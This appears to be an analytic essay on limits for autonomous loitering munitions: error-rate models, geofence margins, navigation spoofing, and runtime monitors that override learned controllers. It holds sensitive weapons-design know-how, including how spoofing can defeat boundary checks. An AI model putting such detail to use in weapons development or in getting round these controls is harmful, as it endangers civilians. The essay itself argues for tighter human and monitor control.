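How much a time limit helps depends on what the munition is likely to find. Few civilian objects resemble an air-defence radar, so suppose the munition identifies missile launchers by their shape, among lorries that look similar. It searches the 100-square-kilometre area at random, sweeping 100 square kilometres an hour. With two such lorries per square kilometre, it encounters 200 an hour and has a 0.001 chance of wrongly attacking each one. The rate of wrong attacks, *w*, is therefore 0.2 an hour. It finds real targets at a rate, *r*, of 1.6 an hour, as it would with two launchers in the area and an 80 percent chance of recognising each one on a pass. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any actual weapon.

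The munition has one warhead, so its first attack ends the search. The chance that it has attacked nothing by time *t* is e^(−(*w* + *r*)*t*). In a short interval d*t* after that, it makes a wrong attack with a chance of *w* d*t*. Adding up these chances from the start of the search to the time limit *T* gives

P(wrong attack) = *w*/(*w* + *r*) × (1 − e^(−(*w* + *r*)*T*))

The first factor is the share of attacks that are wrong, and the second is the chance that the munition attacks anything. If the launchers have driven away since the last survey, *r* is zero and every attack is wrong.

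| | Wrong attack within 30 minutes | Correct attack within 30 minutes | Wrong attack within 2 hours | Correct attack within 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers still there | 6.6% | 52.7% | 10.8% | 86.5% |
| Launchers have left | 9.5% | 0% | 33.0% | 0% |

A time limit matters most when the intelligence is stale. With fresh intelligence, extending the search from half an hour to two hours adds about four percentage points to the chance of a wrong attack and 34 to the chance of a correct one. Some commanders would accept the added risk for that gain. If the launchers have left, the same extension adds 23 points to the chance of a wrong attack, with no chance of a correct one.

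The commander usually does not know which row of the table applies. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance at the start that the launchers have left. An attack in the first moments of the search then has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that half an hour passes without an attack is 90 percent if the launchers have left and 41 percent if they are still there, so half an hour without an attack raises the chance that they have left from 50 to 69 percent. An attack at that point would have a 29 percent chance of being wrong. After two hours without an attack, the chance that the launchers have left is 96 percent, and an attack would have a 76 percent chance of being wrong.

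The longer the munition searches without finding a target, the less trustworthy its attacks become, even though its sensors and software have not changed. This is a good reason to end the search instead of extending it. An operator asked for another half-hour should ask what anyone has learned about the area since launch.

In the model, a larger area also raises the share of attacks that are wrong. If the same two launchers could be anywhere in a square with sides twice as long, the munition would come across them a quarter as often, at 0.4 times an hour, but it would meet just as many lorries. One attack in three would then be wrong, compared with one in nine in the smaller square. No time limit changes that share while the launchers remain, so lowering it requires a better target profile or a better choice of area.

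The formula assumes that encounters are independent and that the rates stay constant. But the software will probably classify the same lorry the same way on each pass, rightly or wrongly, so repeated passes over the same lorries would add less risk than the formula predicts. A change in the weather or an unfamiliar paint scheme is more dangerous, because it can raise the chance of error for every lorry at once. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.001, which would need tests to support it.

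### Number of engagements

For a weapon that can strike more than once, the commander sets a numerical limit based on how many targets intelligence officers expect and how many must be destroyed to complete the mission. The limit should specify whether it counts releases or targets. Two missiles fired at one launcher are two releases but one target, so "no more than two" could permit attacks on either one or two objects.

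The cap limits how often a weapon can repeat an error. In the model, a weapon with unlimited ammunition and no cap would have a 33 percent chance of making at least one wrong attack within two hours, whether or not the launchers were there. With a cap of one and the launchers present, the chance is 10.8 percent, because a correct strike usually ends the search before the weapon has encountered many more lorries. If the launchers have left, the cap does not reduce this chance, because there is no correct target whose destruction would end the search.

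A commander who launches several munitions has to cap the total for the operation as well as capping each munition. If ten single-warhead munitions search for half an hour after the launchers have gone, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 63 percent, assuming their errors are independent. The ICRC also points out that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which nobody can predict from the individual munitions.

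The number of strikes also matters legally. The ICRC accepts that a commander who attacks several radars to disable an air-defence system may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. If the strikes are not connected in this way, each has to be worth its own expected harm to civilians. If destroying three radars would open the route for aircraft, a fourth strike might add very little, and a cap of three would stop the weapon until a person had considered whether to allow it.

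### Conditions, and who can know them

Engineers of automated cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions they design a driving system to work in. SAE International, an engineering standards body, includes geography, time of day, weather and road features in its definition. For example, a company might design a driverless taxi to work on mapped streets in one city, below a certain speed and when there is no snow.

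Weapons need an equivalent, and the people who built and tested the weapon should write the first draft. They can express weather limits as visibility in metres or rainfall in millimetres an hour. For clutter, meaning objects and signals that a sensor may confuse with the target, they can use lookalikes per square kilometre or false detections per hour. For sensor health, they can require a passed self-test and a minimum signal strength. These limits guard against relying on a known error rate in conditions where it no longer holds. The ICRC similarly expects users to understand how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors.

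In the search model, a single condition can matter a great deal. Suppose fog covers the area a tenth of the time, and the chance of wrongly attacking a lorry is 0.0001 in clear air and 0.0091 in fog. The average is still 0.001, so a commander who knew only the average would have no reason to forbid attacks in fog. But with the launchers present, the chance of a wrong attack within half an hour is 0.7 percent in clear air and 44 percent in fog. Forbidding attacks in fog would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk and rule out one mission in ten.

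The comparison with cars has limits, though. An operational design domain describes where a machine works, which covers most of what matters for a taxi. But a munition can work perfectly in perfect weather and still be wrong to attack, because a family is sheltering next to the launcher. An enemy army may well also put out fake launchers to deceive the munition, whereas people rarely put out fake lane markings to defeat a taxi.

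For a commander, the more useful distinction is between conditions the weapon can sense and conditions only people can know. The munition can test its own seeker, detect some kinds of jamming and count the objects that resemble its target. It cannot detect that a ceasefire began at noon. It also cannot confirm that no friendly troops are in the square, as the commander in the original example required, unless those troops carry identifying equipment. Civilian presence falls partly in both groups. A thermal camera may detect four people beside a launcher, but it cannot show whether they are the launcher's crew.

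People have to turn conditions of the second kind into something the munition can check. One way is an expiry time, set to match how long somebody is willing to vouch for the area. Another is a signal that the operator keeps renewing while the area remains clear. If the signal stops, the munition stops attacking. Jamming would therefore end the attack, so some missions would fail, but this is the safer way to fail. Forces can also try to keep people out of the area. SIPRI describes how they declare exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft, or put up barriers and warnings on land. A zone only helps if people know about it and can stay away.

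Planners can practise these choices using a set of fictional wars from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes military situations in which someone might use a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and leaves users to add their own weapons and rules. Variables such as the reliability of intelligence, civilian presence, the environment and communications each have favourable, adverse and uncertain versions, so these four alone allow 81 combinations. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed four workshops for delegates based on the scenarios during the experts' session in August and September 2026.

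One scenario is an attack on air defences in the urban cluster around Beta Prime, an invented city. It resembles the radar mission, but the radars are now among a large civilian population. Suppose the commander is unsure about both visibility and the presence of civilians. The commander could launch despite the doubt about visibility if the munition can measure it and hold back when it is poor. The munition cannot check for civilians in the same way, so the commander should plan as if they were present. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects, which would rule out this mission in most cities.

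Persi Paoli and colleagues also suggest working backwards from what the law requires in a scenario to what the weapon must be able to do. Suppose a radar in Beta Prime stands 300 metres from a hospital and the warhead's fragments are dangerous up to 120 metres from the explosion. To keep the fragments away from the hospital, the munition must land within 180 metres of the radar. If the designers cannot show that it will do so even when someone interferes with its navigation, the commander needs a different weapon or target.

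### How real weapons trade one limit against another

A weapon can stay active for a long time if other limits are tight enough. SIPRI argues that systems with long operating periods need narrower target profiles and stricter limits on area, as well as fail-safe mechanisms and control over the surroundings. Three real weapons illustrate this trade-off in different ways. The times and areas below are round figures assumed for comparison, not specifications.

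| Weapon | Assumed active time | Assumed area | Area × time (km²-hours) | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone missile | 1 minute | 10 km² | 0.17 | Armoured vehicles |
| Radar munition in the example | 30 minutes | 100 km² | 50 | One model of radar |
| Ship defence gun | 24 hours | 7 km² | about 170 | Incoming missiles |
| CAPTOR mine | 4 months | 3 km² | about 9,000 | Submarines |

The original version of Brimstone, a British missile, was designed to attack columns of tanks, possibly out of the pilot's sight. Users could program where its radar seeker would start searching, so that the missile could fly over friendly troops without looking for targets. The seeker cannot distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones, so the search area has to exclude friendly tanks. That works when there is a front line with enemy armour on the far side. In Afghanistan, the Royal Air Force faced fighters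 who lived among civilians and had no tank columns, so it adopted a version with an added laser seeker, which let a person mark the individual target.

A ship defence gun such as the American Phalanx may stay in automatic mode for hours, but it covers only a small circle that moves with the ship, and it looks for fast objects that are coming closer. Very few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile, and crews supervise the gun and can stop it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. The limits on range and target type did not account for a friendly ship behind the false target.

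CAPTOR, a retired United States Navy mine, was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. It detected submarines by sound, ignored surface ships and could wait for months before releasing its single torpedo. It therefore combined a very long duration with a fixed position, a narrow target profile and a limit of one engagement. Submarines are also legally suitable targets for such a weapon because, according to the ICRC, a profile based on a military submarine's signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship. But a mine cannot reliably identify whose submarine it has detected, so a navy has to keep its own away.

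At the invented rate of change used earlier, a commander who accepts a 5 percent risk of relevant change could approve about 51 square kilometre-hours. CAPTOR's figure is about 180 times that, so it would carry the same risk only where relevant changes are about 180 times rarer. Such a low rate is believable if only submarines can trigger the weapon and few of them pass, but absurd for a mine that attacks any ship in a busy strait.

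Even with strict limits on targets, a weapon can cause unintended damage in some locations. The UNIDIR compendium includes a minelaying scenario set in the Sigma Reaches, an invented chokepoint with reefs, undersea communication cables and pipelines. A weapon like CAPTOR might attack no merchant ships there and still damage a pipeline, because its torpedo can travel a long way from the capsule before it explodes. Planners would have to limit where the torpedo could go as well as where the mine sits.

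### Fixed caps or case-by-case limits

Governments disagree about how far international rules should fix these limits in advance. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) names the types of limit but gives no figures, and the ICRC's position paper gives none for the limits it seeks.

Some older treaties set numerical limits. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts a weapon if, among other conditions, it holds fewer than ten submunitions and each one detects and engages a single object. Landmine rules that states agreed in 1996 require at least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by an aircraft or gun to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allow no more than one in a thousand to still work as a mine after 120 days.

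The best argument for fixed caps is that case-by-case limits depend on uncertain estimates, made by a commander who also wants the mission to go ahead. In the search model, a commander who believes that the chance of wrongly attacking a lorry is 0.0001, when it is really 0.001, will underestimate the half-hour risk almost tenfold. A 30-minute cap stays the same whatever the commander believes. Engineers can build it in, testers can check it, and investigators can establish afterwards whether anyone exceeded it. The ICRC adds that states disagree about which limits existing law implies, and that specific rules would give developers and users more certainty.

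Opponents of fixed caps can point to the variety of weapons and battlefields. In June 2019 SIPRI and the ICRC had a group of experts work through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. The scenarios varied the presence of civilians, the target profile, the sensors and the communications. SIPRI and the ICRC concluded that probably no combination of controls suits every situation. The real weapons described above support that conclusion. A time limit long enough for CAPTOR would not restrain a loitering munition at all. A half-hour limit on every weapon would make a ship's crew keep renewing permission for a gun that may have two or three seconds to stop a missile. SIPRI also warns that writing the requirements for human control in technical detail could be counterproductive. Commanders might also treat a cap as an entitlement and use the full 30 minutes without asking whether ten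 would be enough.

Some experts at the 2019 meeting expected better technology to reduce the need for user control, which would eventually make today's caps look too strict. Others held that the law requires human judgement however good the weapon becomes. The search model gives some support to both views. A tenfold better classifier would cut the risk from lorries about tenfold, but it would not detect that a ceasefire had begun.

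The history of landmines is probably the best evidence available, and it suggests that neither time limits alone nor precautions left to users are enough. The 1996 figures limited how long a scattered mine stayed dangerous, but a child could still set one off as easily as a soldier. The next year, a large majority of states decided that such restrictions were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. SIPRI records that fences and warning signs put up by users around minefields also failed to protect civilians. The cluster-munition rule is better designed in this respect, because it combines a numerical limit with a requirement about targets and applies to one class of weapon.

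A sensible compromise would be for governments to set a ceiling for each class of weapon and target when they approve a weapon, and to let commanders choose lower limits for each mission. The ceiling for munitions that search for vehicles on land could then be strict without affecting mines that detect submarines by sound. Each ceiling should apply to the whole operation and restart only after someone has looked at the area again. Otherwise, an operator could get around a 30-minute ceiling by sending a second munition into the same area at minute 30.

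## How a weapon detects and respects its limits

After launch, software on the munition has to enforce the limits that people have set. Several times a second, it estimates the munition's position, the time and any conditions its sensors can measure, and compares them with those limits. It then predicts whether an attack that started or continued now would end within the limits, and accordingly allows the attack, blocks it or triggers the fallback.

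The software should block any attack that would break a limit, but start the fallback only once no attack at all could finish inside the limits. Suppose a radar of the right model transmits from just inside the edge of the square, and the munition could hit it only by swinging out over the boundary. The software should block that attack but keep searching, because the munition may be able to reach another radar without leaving the square.

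A fail-safe loop also treats missing information as an unmet condition. If the commander has forbidden attacks in poor visibility and the visibility sensor fails, the software has no reading to compare with the limit. Badly written code might skip the check and allow the attack. The software should block the attack, as the old railway signal returns to danger when its cable snaps.

### Timing the impact

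The time limit has to apply to the impact, not the start of the attack. With the 40-second engagement assumed earlier, the munition must select a target by 29:20. If it has not, the fallback should begin then.

Forty seconds is only an estimate. If one engagement in a hundred takes more than 55 seconds, perhaps because of a headwind, a cautious designer would plan for 55 and move the last selection to 29:05. The software should also keep updating the predicted impact time during the dive so that, until the point of no return, it can abort an attack that is running late.

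That point can be calculated roughly. Late in the dive, the munition may be too low to pull out, but it can still steer its impact away from the target. If its fragments are dangerous up to 120 metres, as in the Beta Prime example, the impact has to move by at least that distance, *s*. With a sideways acceleration *a*, this takes

*t* = √(2*s*/*a*)

At twice the acceleration of gravity, the munition needs 3.5 seconds to turn away from the target. The software and control surfaces need another second to respond, so the point of no return is 4.5 seconds before impact. In the latest permitted attack, the munition selects the radar at 29:20, passes the point of no return at about 29:55 and strikes at 30:00.

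The point of no return also depends on the surroundings, so designers cannot give the weapon one fixed figure for it on every mission. If the munition had to move its impact point 500 metres to clear a housing estate, it would need about eight seconds, and the point of no return would come at about 29:52. An abort at 29:54 would therefore work in open country but not beside the estate.

### Turning before the edge

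An aircraft with fixed wings cannot stop at a boundary, so it has to start turning early. The distance it needs has three parts:

margin = position error + speed × delay + turn radius

The radius of a level turn is *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the bank angle. At 50 metres a second, slightly faster than the cruising speed assumed earlier, and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the radius is 255 metres. A one-second delay adds 50 metres and an assumed position error adds 30, so the munition must begin its turn about 335 metres before the edge.

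This margin is for a munition flying straight at the boundary. One approaching at a shallow angle of 30 degrees would need only about 89 metres, so good software calculates the margin from the current heading. A steady wind of ten metres a second towards the edge would add about 95 metres to the head-on margin. Banking at 60 degrees would reduce the turn radius to 147 metres, but the wings would have to carry twice the aircraft's weight.

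If the munition loses satellite navigation, it has to rely on inertial navigation, which adds up measured accelerations and rotations from the last known position. Small measurement errors accumulate, so the position error grows. At an assumed drift of one nautical mile an hour, ten minutes without satellites adds about 309 metres of error. The table shows how much of the original square remains if the munition must be able to turn back from any heading.

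| Minutes without satellite navigation | Added drift | Head-on margin | Usable part of the 100 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 335 m | 87 km² |
| 10 | 309 m | 644 m | 76 km² |
| 30 | 926 m | 1,261 m | 56 km² |
| 50 | 1,543 m | 1,878 m | 39 km² |

The last row is for jamming that lasts from launch through the transit and the whole search. Even then, the margin grows by only half a metre a second, so the munition has plenty of time to move inwards.

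The assumed drift is optimistic, though, because it is roughly what an airliner's inertial system achieves. *SAFEGUARD*, a NASA paper by Young, Dill and colleagues on geofences for drones, notes that small unmanned aircraft usually carry lower-grade sensors. With ten times the drift, ten minutes without satellite navigation would leave only about 10 of the original 100 square kilometres. A planner who expects jamming therefore needs to know the quality of the inertial unit before drawing the square.

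### False positions and false times

An enemy can jam or spoof satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the receiver cannot determine its position or time, as KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports* explains. Spoofing sends an imitation signal that produces a false position. Spoofing is the greater danger to an operating limit, because every check in the loop can pass even though the munition is not at that position.

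As a basic defence, the software should compare the satellite position with the inertial one and stop using the satellite data if the two differ by more than inertial drift could cause. This check cannot catch smaller differences, so the margin should allow for drift even when satellite reception looks normal.

Margins that grow with uncertainty are a second defence, but at some point the munition's position estimate becomes too uncertain for any attack. The commander or designer can set this limit in advance. If the limit is 500 metres, a position estimate that starts with an error of 30 metres and drifts at the assumed rate will reach it after about 15 minutes. The munition should then begin a fallback that does not depend on an accurate position.

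Time is much easier to protect. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million would be wrong by 0.06 seconds after the 50-minute mission, so the munition does not need satellite time after launch. But a countdown that starts when the munition enters the square will never start if a false position places the munition outside it. An expiry time fixed before launch avoids this problem, in addition to its advantage with stale surveys.

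### Stray drones around the Baltic

Some long-range drones lost their way during Ukraine's attacks on Russian ports in 2026. In late March, drones entered all three Baltic states within about 48 hours (Military Times, *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States*, 2026). One hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was striking that night. Nobody was hurt, although the commander of Estonia's forces was fairly sure that the drone carried explosives. In May, a NATO jet shot down another drone over Estonia about 15 minutes after it crossed the border (Global News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). Drones were still straying in November, when at least four entered Baltic airspace in one night (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia,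 Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

Finland has the clearest finding on the cause. Its police and border guards investigated four drones, all carrying explosives, that came down there in March and April. They concluded that strong satellite jamming and the weather had together pushed them off course, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. This makes sense because a drone that has lost its satellite fix and only holds a compass heading cannot correct for wind. A crosswind of ten metres a second would carry it 36 kilometres sideways in an hour.

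The evidence on the Estonian cases is weaker. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) gives defence minister Martin Herem's count of 39 drones on 12 days, with six crashes. Herem lists errors in a drone's settings and Russian air defences, electronic or physical, as possible causes, but says nobody can give a substantiated reason why one drone crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia. Ukraine accuses Russia of redirecting its drones, but Military Times says it is unclear whether Russia does so deliberately or the drones stray as a side effect of jamming that protects the ports.

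Herem compares the 39 drones with the thousands that have attacked targets in nearby parts of Russia. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 2 percent entered Estonia, though Estonian radars detect low-flying objects only intermittently and may have missed some. The incursions still brought down Latvia's government, although that failure rate would be tolerable for many machines.

People probably chose the targets of most of these drones in advance, so most were probably not autonomous weapons. But a loitering munition that uses satellite navigation would face the same problem. A geofence along the Estonian border could not stop a drone whose software placed it over Russia. An inertial cross-check and a limit on position uncertainty would have had a better chance, because both can work even when the false position is inside the permitted area.

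### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

The loop works as described only if the software does what its designers intended. The part that searches for targets may be very large, or may include a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples and is hard to predict from its code. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School had warned that there was no route to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

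Runtime assurance avoids this problem. Engineers leave the complex controller unproven and add a small runtime monitor that checks the controller's behaviour during operation and can override it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out a general design for doing this on aircraft, as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain the reasoning behind the standard's revision.

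The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its four parts as an unverified complex controller, a monitor, a switch and a backup controller. On the radar munition, they could work as follows.

The complex controller outputs a command, such as to fly straight on and investigate a signal. The monitor calculates where the command would put the munition by the next check, and whether the backup could still keep it inside the square from there. If so, the switch passes the command to the control surfaces. Otherwise, the switch connects the backup, which disables the attack and makes a level turn towards the middle of the square.

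Suppose the munition is well inside the square, flying straight at an edge 338 metres away, and the loop runs ten times a second. The munition could still turn in time if it started now, but by the next check it will be 333 metres from the edge, which is too close. The monitor therefore has to act now. A monitor that checked only whether the munition was inside the square would not act until it was too late to turn.

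The same method can enforce the time limit. When the complex controller issues a dive command, the monitor predicts the time and place of impact and rejects the command if either falls outside the limits. The monitor can also reject an attack if the target type is not on the approved list. Each check is only as reliable as the information the monitor uses, and for the target type it relies on the complex controller's recognition of the target.

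The monitor needs to be independent as well as simple. Young and colleagues note that commercial drones often run their geofence on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, so one crash can disable both. Installing several copies of a learned controller would not solve the problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that such copies are prone to the same faults, which would undermine the three-computer vote described earlier. A monitor should have its own processor, a separate source of position data and a direct way to prevent the warhead from arming.

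Several studies have tried to make Simplex easier to use. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) derives the switching rule automatically from a mathematical proof that the backup is safe. In a case study of a small electricity grid run by a neural network, the design stayed safe even when attackers interfered with that controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup beforehand by adding checks during operation. It shows that neural networks could then prevent collisions in groups of F-16s despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands. This approach would let engineers use a more capable backup, but proving the system safe would depend more on the on-board checks.

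### Barrier functions

The monitor needs a rule for when to intervene. A barrier function supplies one by reducing the aircraft's state *x*, which includes its position, heading and speed, to a single number *h*(*x*). The number is positive inside the limit, zero at the edge and negative outside. The safety condition is

*ḣ*(*x*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a function that is zero at zero and increases with *h*. The aircraft may approach the limit quickly from far away, but it must approach more slowly as it gets closer and stop approaching once it reaches the limit. If it starts inside the limit and the condition always holds, it never crosses the limit.

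Choosing *h* is the difficult part. Suppose an engineer sets *h* to the munition's distance from the edge in metres and *α*(*h*) to 0.2*h*. If the munition flies straight towards the edge at 50 metres a second, the condition first restricts it at 250 metres. Its turn radius is 255 metres, so it can no longer avoid crossing the edge. The formula is correct, but this *h* doesn't account for how slowly the munition turns. A barrier function is valid only if the munition always has an available command that satisfies the condition.

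Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with this by having a computer simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The value of *h* is then the smallest clearance along that simulated path, provided that the path also ends in a state the backup can maintain. Their system, Guardrails, does not switch abruptly. It mixes the two commands:

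command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

Inside the safe region, the backup's share of control is *λ* = e^(−*βh*), where *h* is the remaining clearance and *β* determines how early the system intervenes. If *β* were 0.01 per metre, for example, the backup would have 5 percent of the control at 300 metres of clearance, 37 percent at 100 metres and all of it at zero.

Engineers disagree about whether to blend control. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that blended designs are hard to verify because control changes hands continuously. It also finds that the usual barrier-function filters can chatter (switch rapidly) and need a lot of on-board computation. It favours Simplex for machines with limited computing power, though its own method is a form of Simplex. Singletary and colleagues have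 a proof for their blended system, which also avoids the heaviest computation. A clean switch still seems better for a munition, because it has no pilot to keep comfortable and gains little from carrying out part of a rejected attack.

These proofs assume that the position estimate is accurate, that the model matches the aircraft, and that the backup ends in a condition the aircraft can maintain indefinitely. A munition circling in the middle of its square does not meet the last assumption, because it will run out of fuel. The proof can therefore show that the munition will stay inside the boundary while it has fuel, but a flying warhead still has no safe state to end in.

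A time limit also needs different treatment from a boundary. If *h* is the time remaining, it falls by one second every second, whatever the steering command. The monitor can enforce the limit only by making sure the munition has stopped attacking by the time *h* reaches zero.

### Evidence from aircraft

The system with the longest record in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It uses stored terrain data and the aircraft's position and velocity to predict a crash, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). The software acts only at the last possible moment because needless interruptions would be a nuisance to pilots in combat. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when a collision would otherwise occur.

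AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots between its introduction in 2014 and July 2020. A later, undated count in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These figures come from the system's developers, and the counts of saves don't include failures or unnecessary interventions. Even so, the system has clearly saved lives by overriding pilots at the last moment. Its task is easier than that of a munition's monitor, because the terrain is fixed and mapped in a database, and climbing away is nearly always a good fallback.

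NASA's Safeguard is closer to what a munition would need. Young and colleagues designed it as a separate unit that monitors a small drone's position and can terminate its flight. The unit holds a hard boundary, loaded before take-off, and calculates two others inside it. The terminate boundary lies a distance *ε* from the hard one, the furthest the drone could travel after the unit terminates its flight. The warning boundary lies further in, at a multiple of *ε*, so that the autopilot or pilot has time to turn away before the unit intervenes.

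Safeguard uses two methods to decide whether the drone is inside a boundary. One draws an imaginary line outwards from the drone and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary; an odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone's position. The NASA engineers used a program for checking mathematical proofs to prove properties of their algorithms, and this helped them find awkward shapes that could have caused errors. They also simulated large numbers of failures, because crashing hundreds of real drones would have been impractical. NASA later carried out real flight terminations on two types of drone (NASA, 2020).

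Some of Safeguard's solutions would not transfer to a loitering munition. Safeguard used a network of ground transmitters as its second source of position, and nobody can install those around an enemy's radars. Cutting the motor is also a poor way to stop a winged aircraft. From a height of 500 metres, a munition that glides eight metres for every metre it descends could travel another four kilometres. Setting *ε* at that distance would leave the munition only 4 of the original 100 square kilometres. The calculation of *ε* is sound, but the designer needs a backup that stops the munition in much less space.

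NASA has continued this work with a monitor that predicts violations, chooses among several responses and reports its actions to the remote operator, according to Ancel (2022). Ancel (2024) describes more than 100 flight experiments. In the first of them, the system recorded the manoeuvres it would have made but did not carry them out. This method is also useful for weapons because engineers can look for wrong decisions without risking the aircraft.

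Learned controllers have flown a much larger aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used to test dogfighting software. The programme made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Safety pilots never had to switch the software off during dogfights, reports DVIDS, a US military news service. But DARPA (2023) acknowledged that live flights had differed from simulation in some respects. A separate monitor is also attractive when software changes this often, because engineers could not easily verify the whole controller again after each revision but could leave the monitor unchanged if its limits stayed the same.

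Singletary and colleagues used the same aircraft to test Guardrails in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break its limits over 14 test points in five flights. In one test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, and the system banked the aircraft until it was flying alongside it. The pilot kept trying to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft did not cross it. The system also held an altitude floor and ceiling about 1,200 metres apart, although the aircraft bounced gently near the limits as the pilot's commands and the backup's opposed each other.

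Singletary and colleagues describe all 14 tests as successful, but the acceleration felt by the pilot briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a *g*. The system had kept its commands within the limit, but the aircraft responded differently from the simplified model. A small overshoot is acceptable when the limit is set for comfort and caution, but at a border it is a violation, so a weapon's margin should allow for errors in the model as well as in the weapon's estimated position. Singletary also runs a company that develops this kind of software, which is another reason to want independent tests.

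Neither set of X-62A flights tested an automatic monitor on a learned controller. DARPA's tests had learned controllers and a human ready to intervene, while the Guardrails tests had an automatic monitor and a human pilot. A weapon out of contact with its operator would need a monitor that could restrain a learned controller without human help. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) describes a controller that was itself trained to satisfy barrier conditions. The simulated aircraft avoided its geofences, but this approach lacks the independence that makes a separate monitor valuable.

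### Conditions the monitor cannot check

A monitor can enforce a geofence because a short calculation shows which side of the boundary the munition is on, but no comparable calculation shows whether civilians are present. The radar munition's seeker cannot detect people, and even a camera would miss those in a cellar.

Adding a more advanced sensor also weakens the case for Simplex. To recognise civilians, the monitor would probably need a learned image classifier, which would be as difficult to prove safe as the controller it checks. *Synergistic Simplex* extends the architecture from control to perception. This may work well for cars, because a simple sensor can detect that something solid is in the way, and the car should brake whatever the object is. It may not work as well for weapons, which have to distinguish between objects that may look very similar.

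A designer could still use a crude rule, such as blocking any attack when a thermal camera detects a person within 120 metres. Engineers could test that rule, and it might suit attacks on unattended radars. But it would block attacks on nearly every missile launcher, because launchers have crews. Where the rule is unsuitable, people have to supply the information about civilians, through the expiry times and renewed permissions described earlier.

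A weapon can check for unfamiliar input by measuring how far an image or signal differs from its training examples, and block the attack if the difference exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. The check may also miss an object that is new in a way it does not measure.

In the earlier search among lookalikes, the munition encounters about 100 lorries in half an hour. Suppose two of them are of a type absent from its training, and the detector catches 90 percent of unfamiliar objects. It would then miss an average of one unfamiliar lorry every five missions. The tested error rate of 0.001 would not apply to that lorry, though the munition would not necessarily attack it. If the detector also raised a false alarm for 5 percent of familiar objects, it would block one in 20 attacks on real launchers.

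Even the 90 percent would be hard to trust, because testers can measure it only with unfamiliar objects they have thought to collect, and an enemy will try to use something else. The detector would also offer little protection against a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar. An alarm is a good reason to block an attack, but a commander should not allow a longer search or a larger area because the detector has raised no alarm.

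## What the weapon does when it cannot finish

When a munition can no longer finish an attack within its limits, a complete fallback specifies both where it will go and what will happen to its explosive. A munition that is only ordered to return could land with its warhead armed, and disarming the warhead does not determine where the aircraft will come down.

### Where the aircraft goes

Breaking off an attack and continuing to search gives up the least. This option is suitable when a radar goes silent, or when the munition could reach its target only by crossing the boundary, provided search time remains. The engine, navigation and seeker must all work, and anyone near a later target is still at risk. If the crew has switched off the radar, the mission may lose little, because the radar cannot guide missiles at passing aircraft while it is off. The option ends at minute 30, when permission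 to search expires.

A hold keeps the aircraft circling, with its seeker off and its attack function locked, until satellite reception returns or an operator answers. The people underneath bear the risk of a crash, and the hold burns fuel that the next fallback will need. If the munition has *E* minutes of fuel, flies at *v* kilometres a minute, has *d* kilometres to go to its next destination and must keep *r* minutes in reserve, the longest hold is

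*E* − *d*/*v* − *r*

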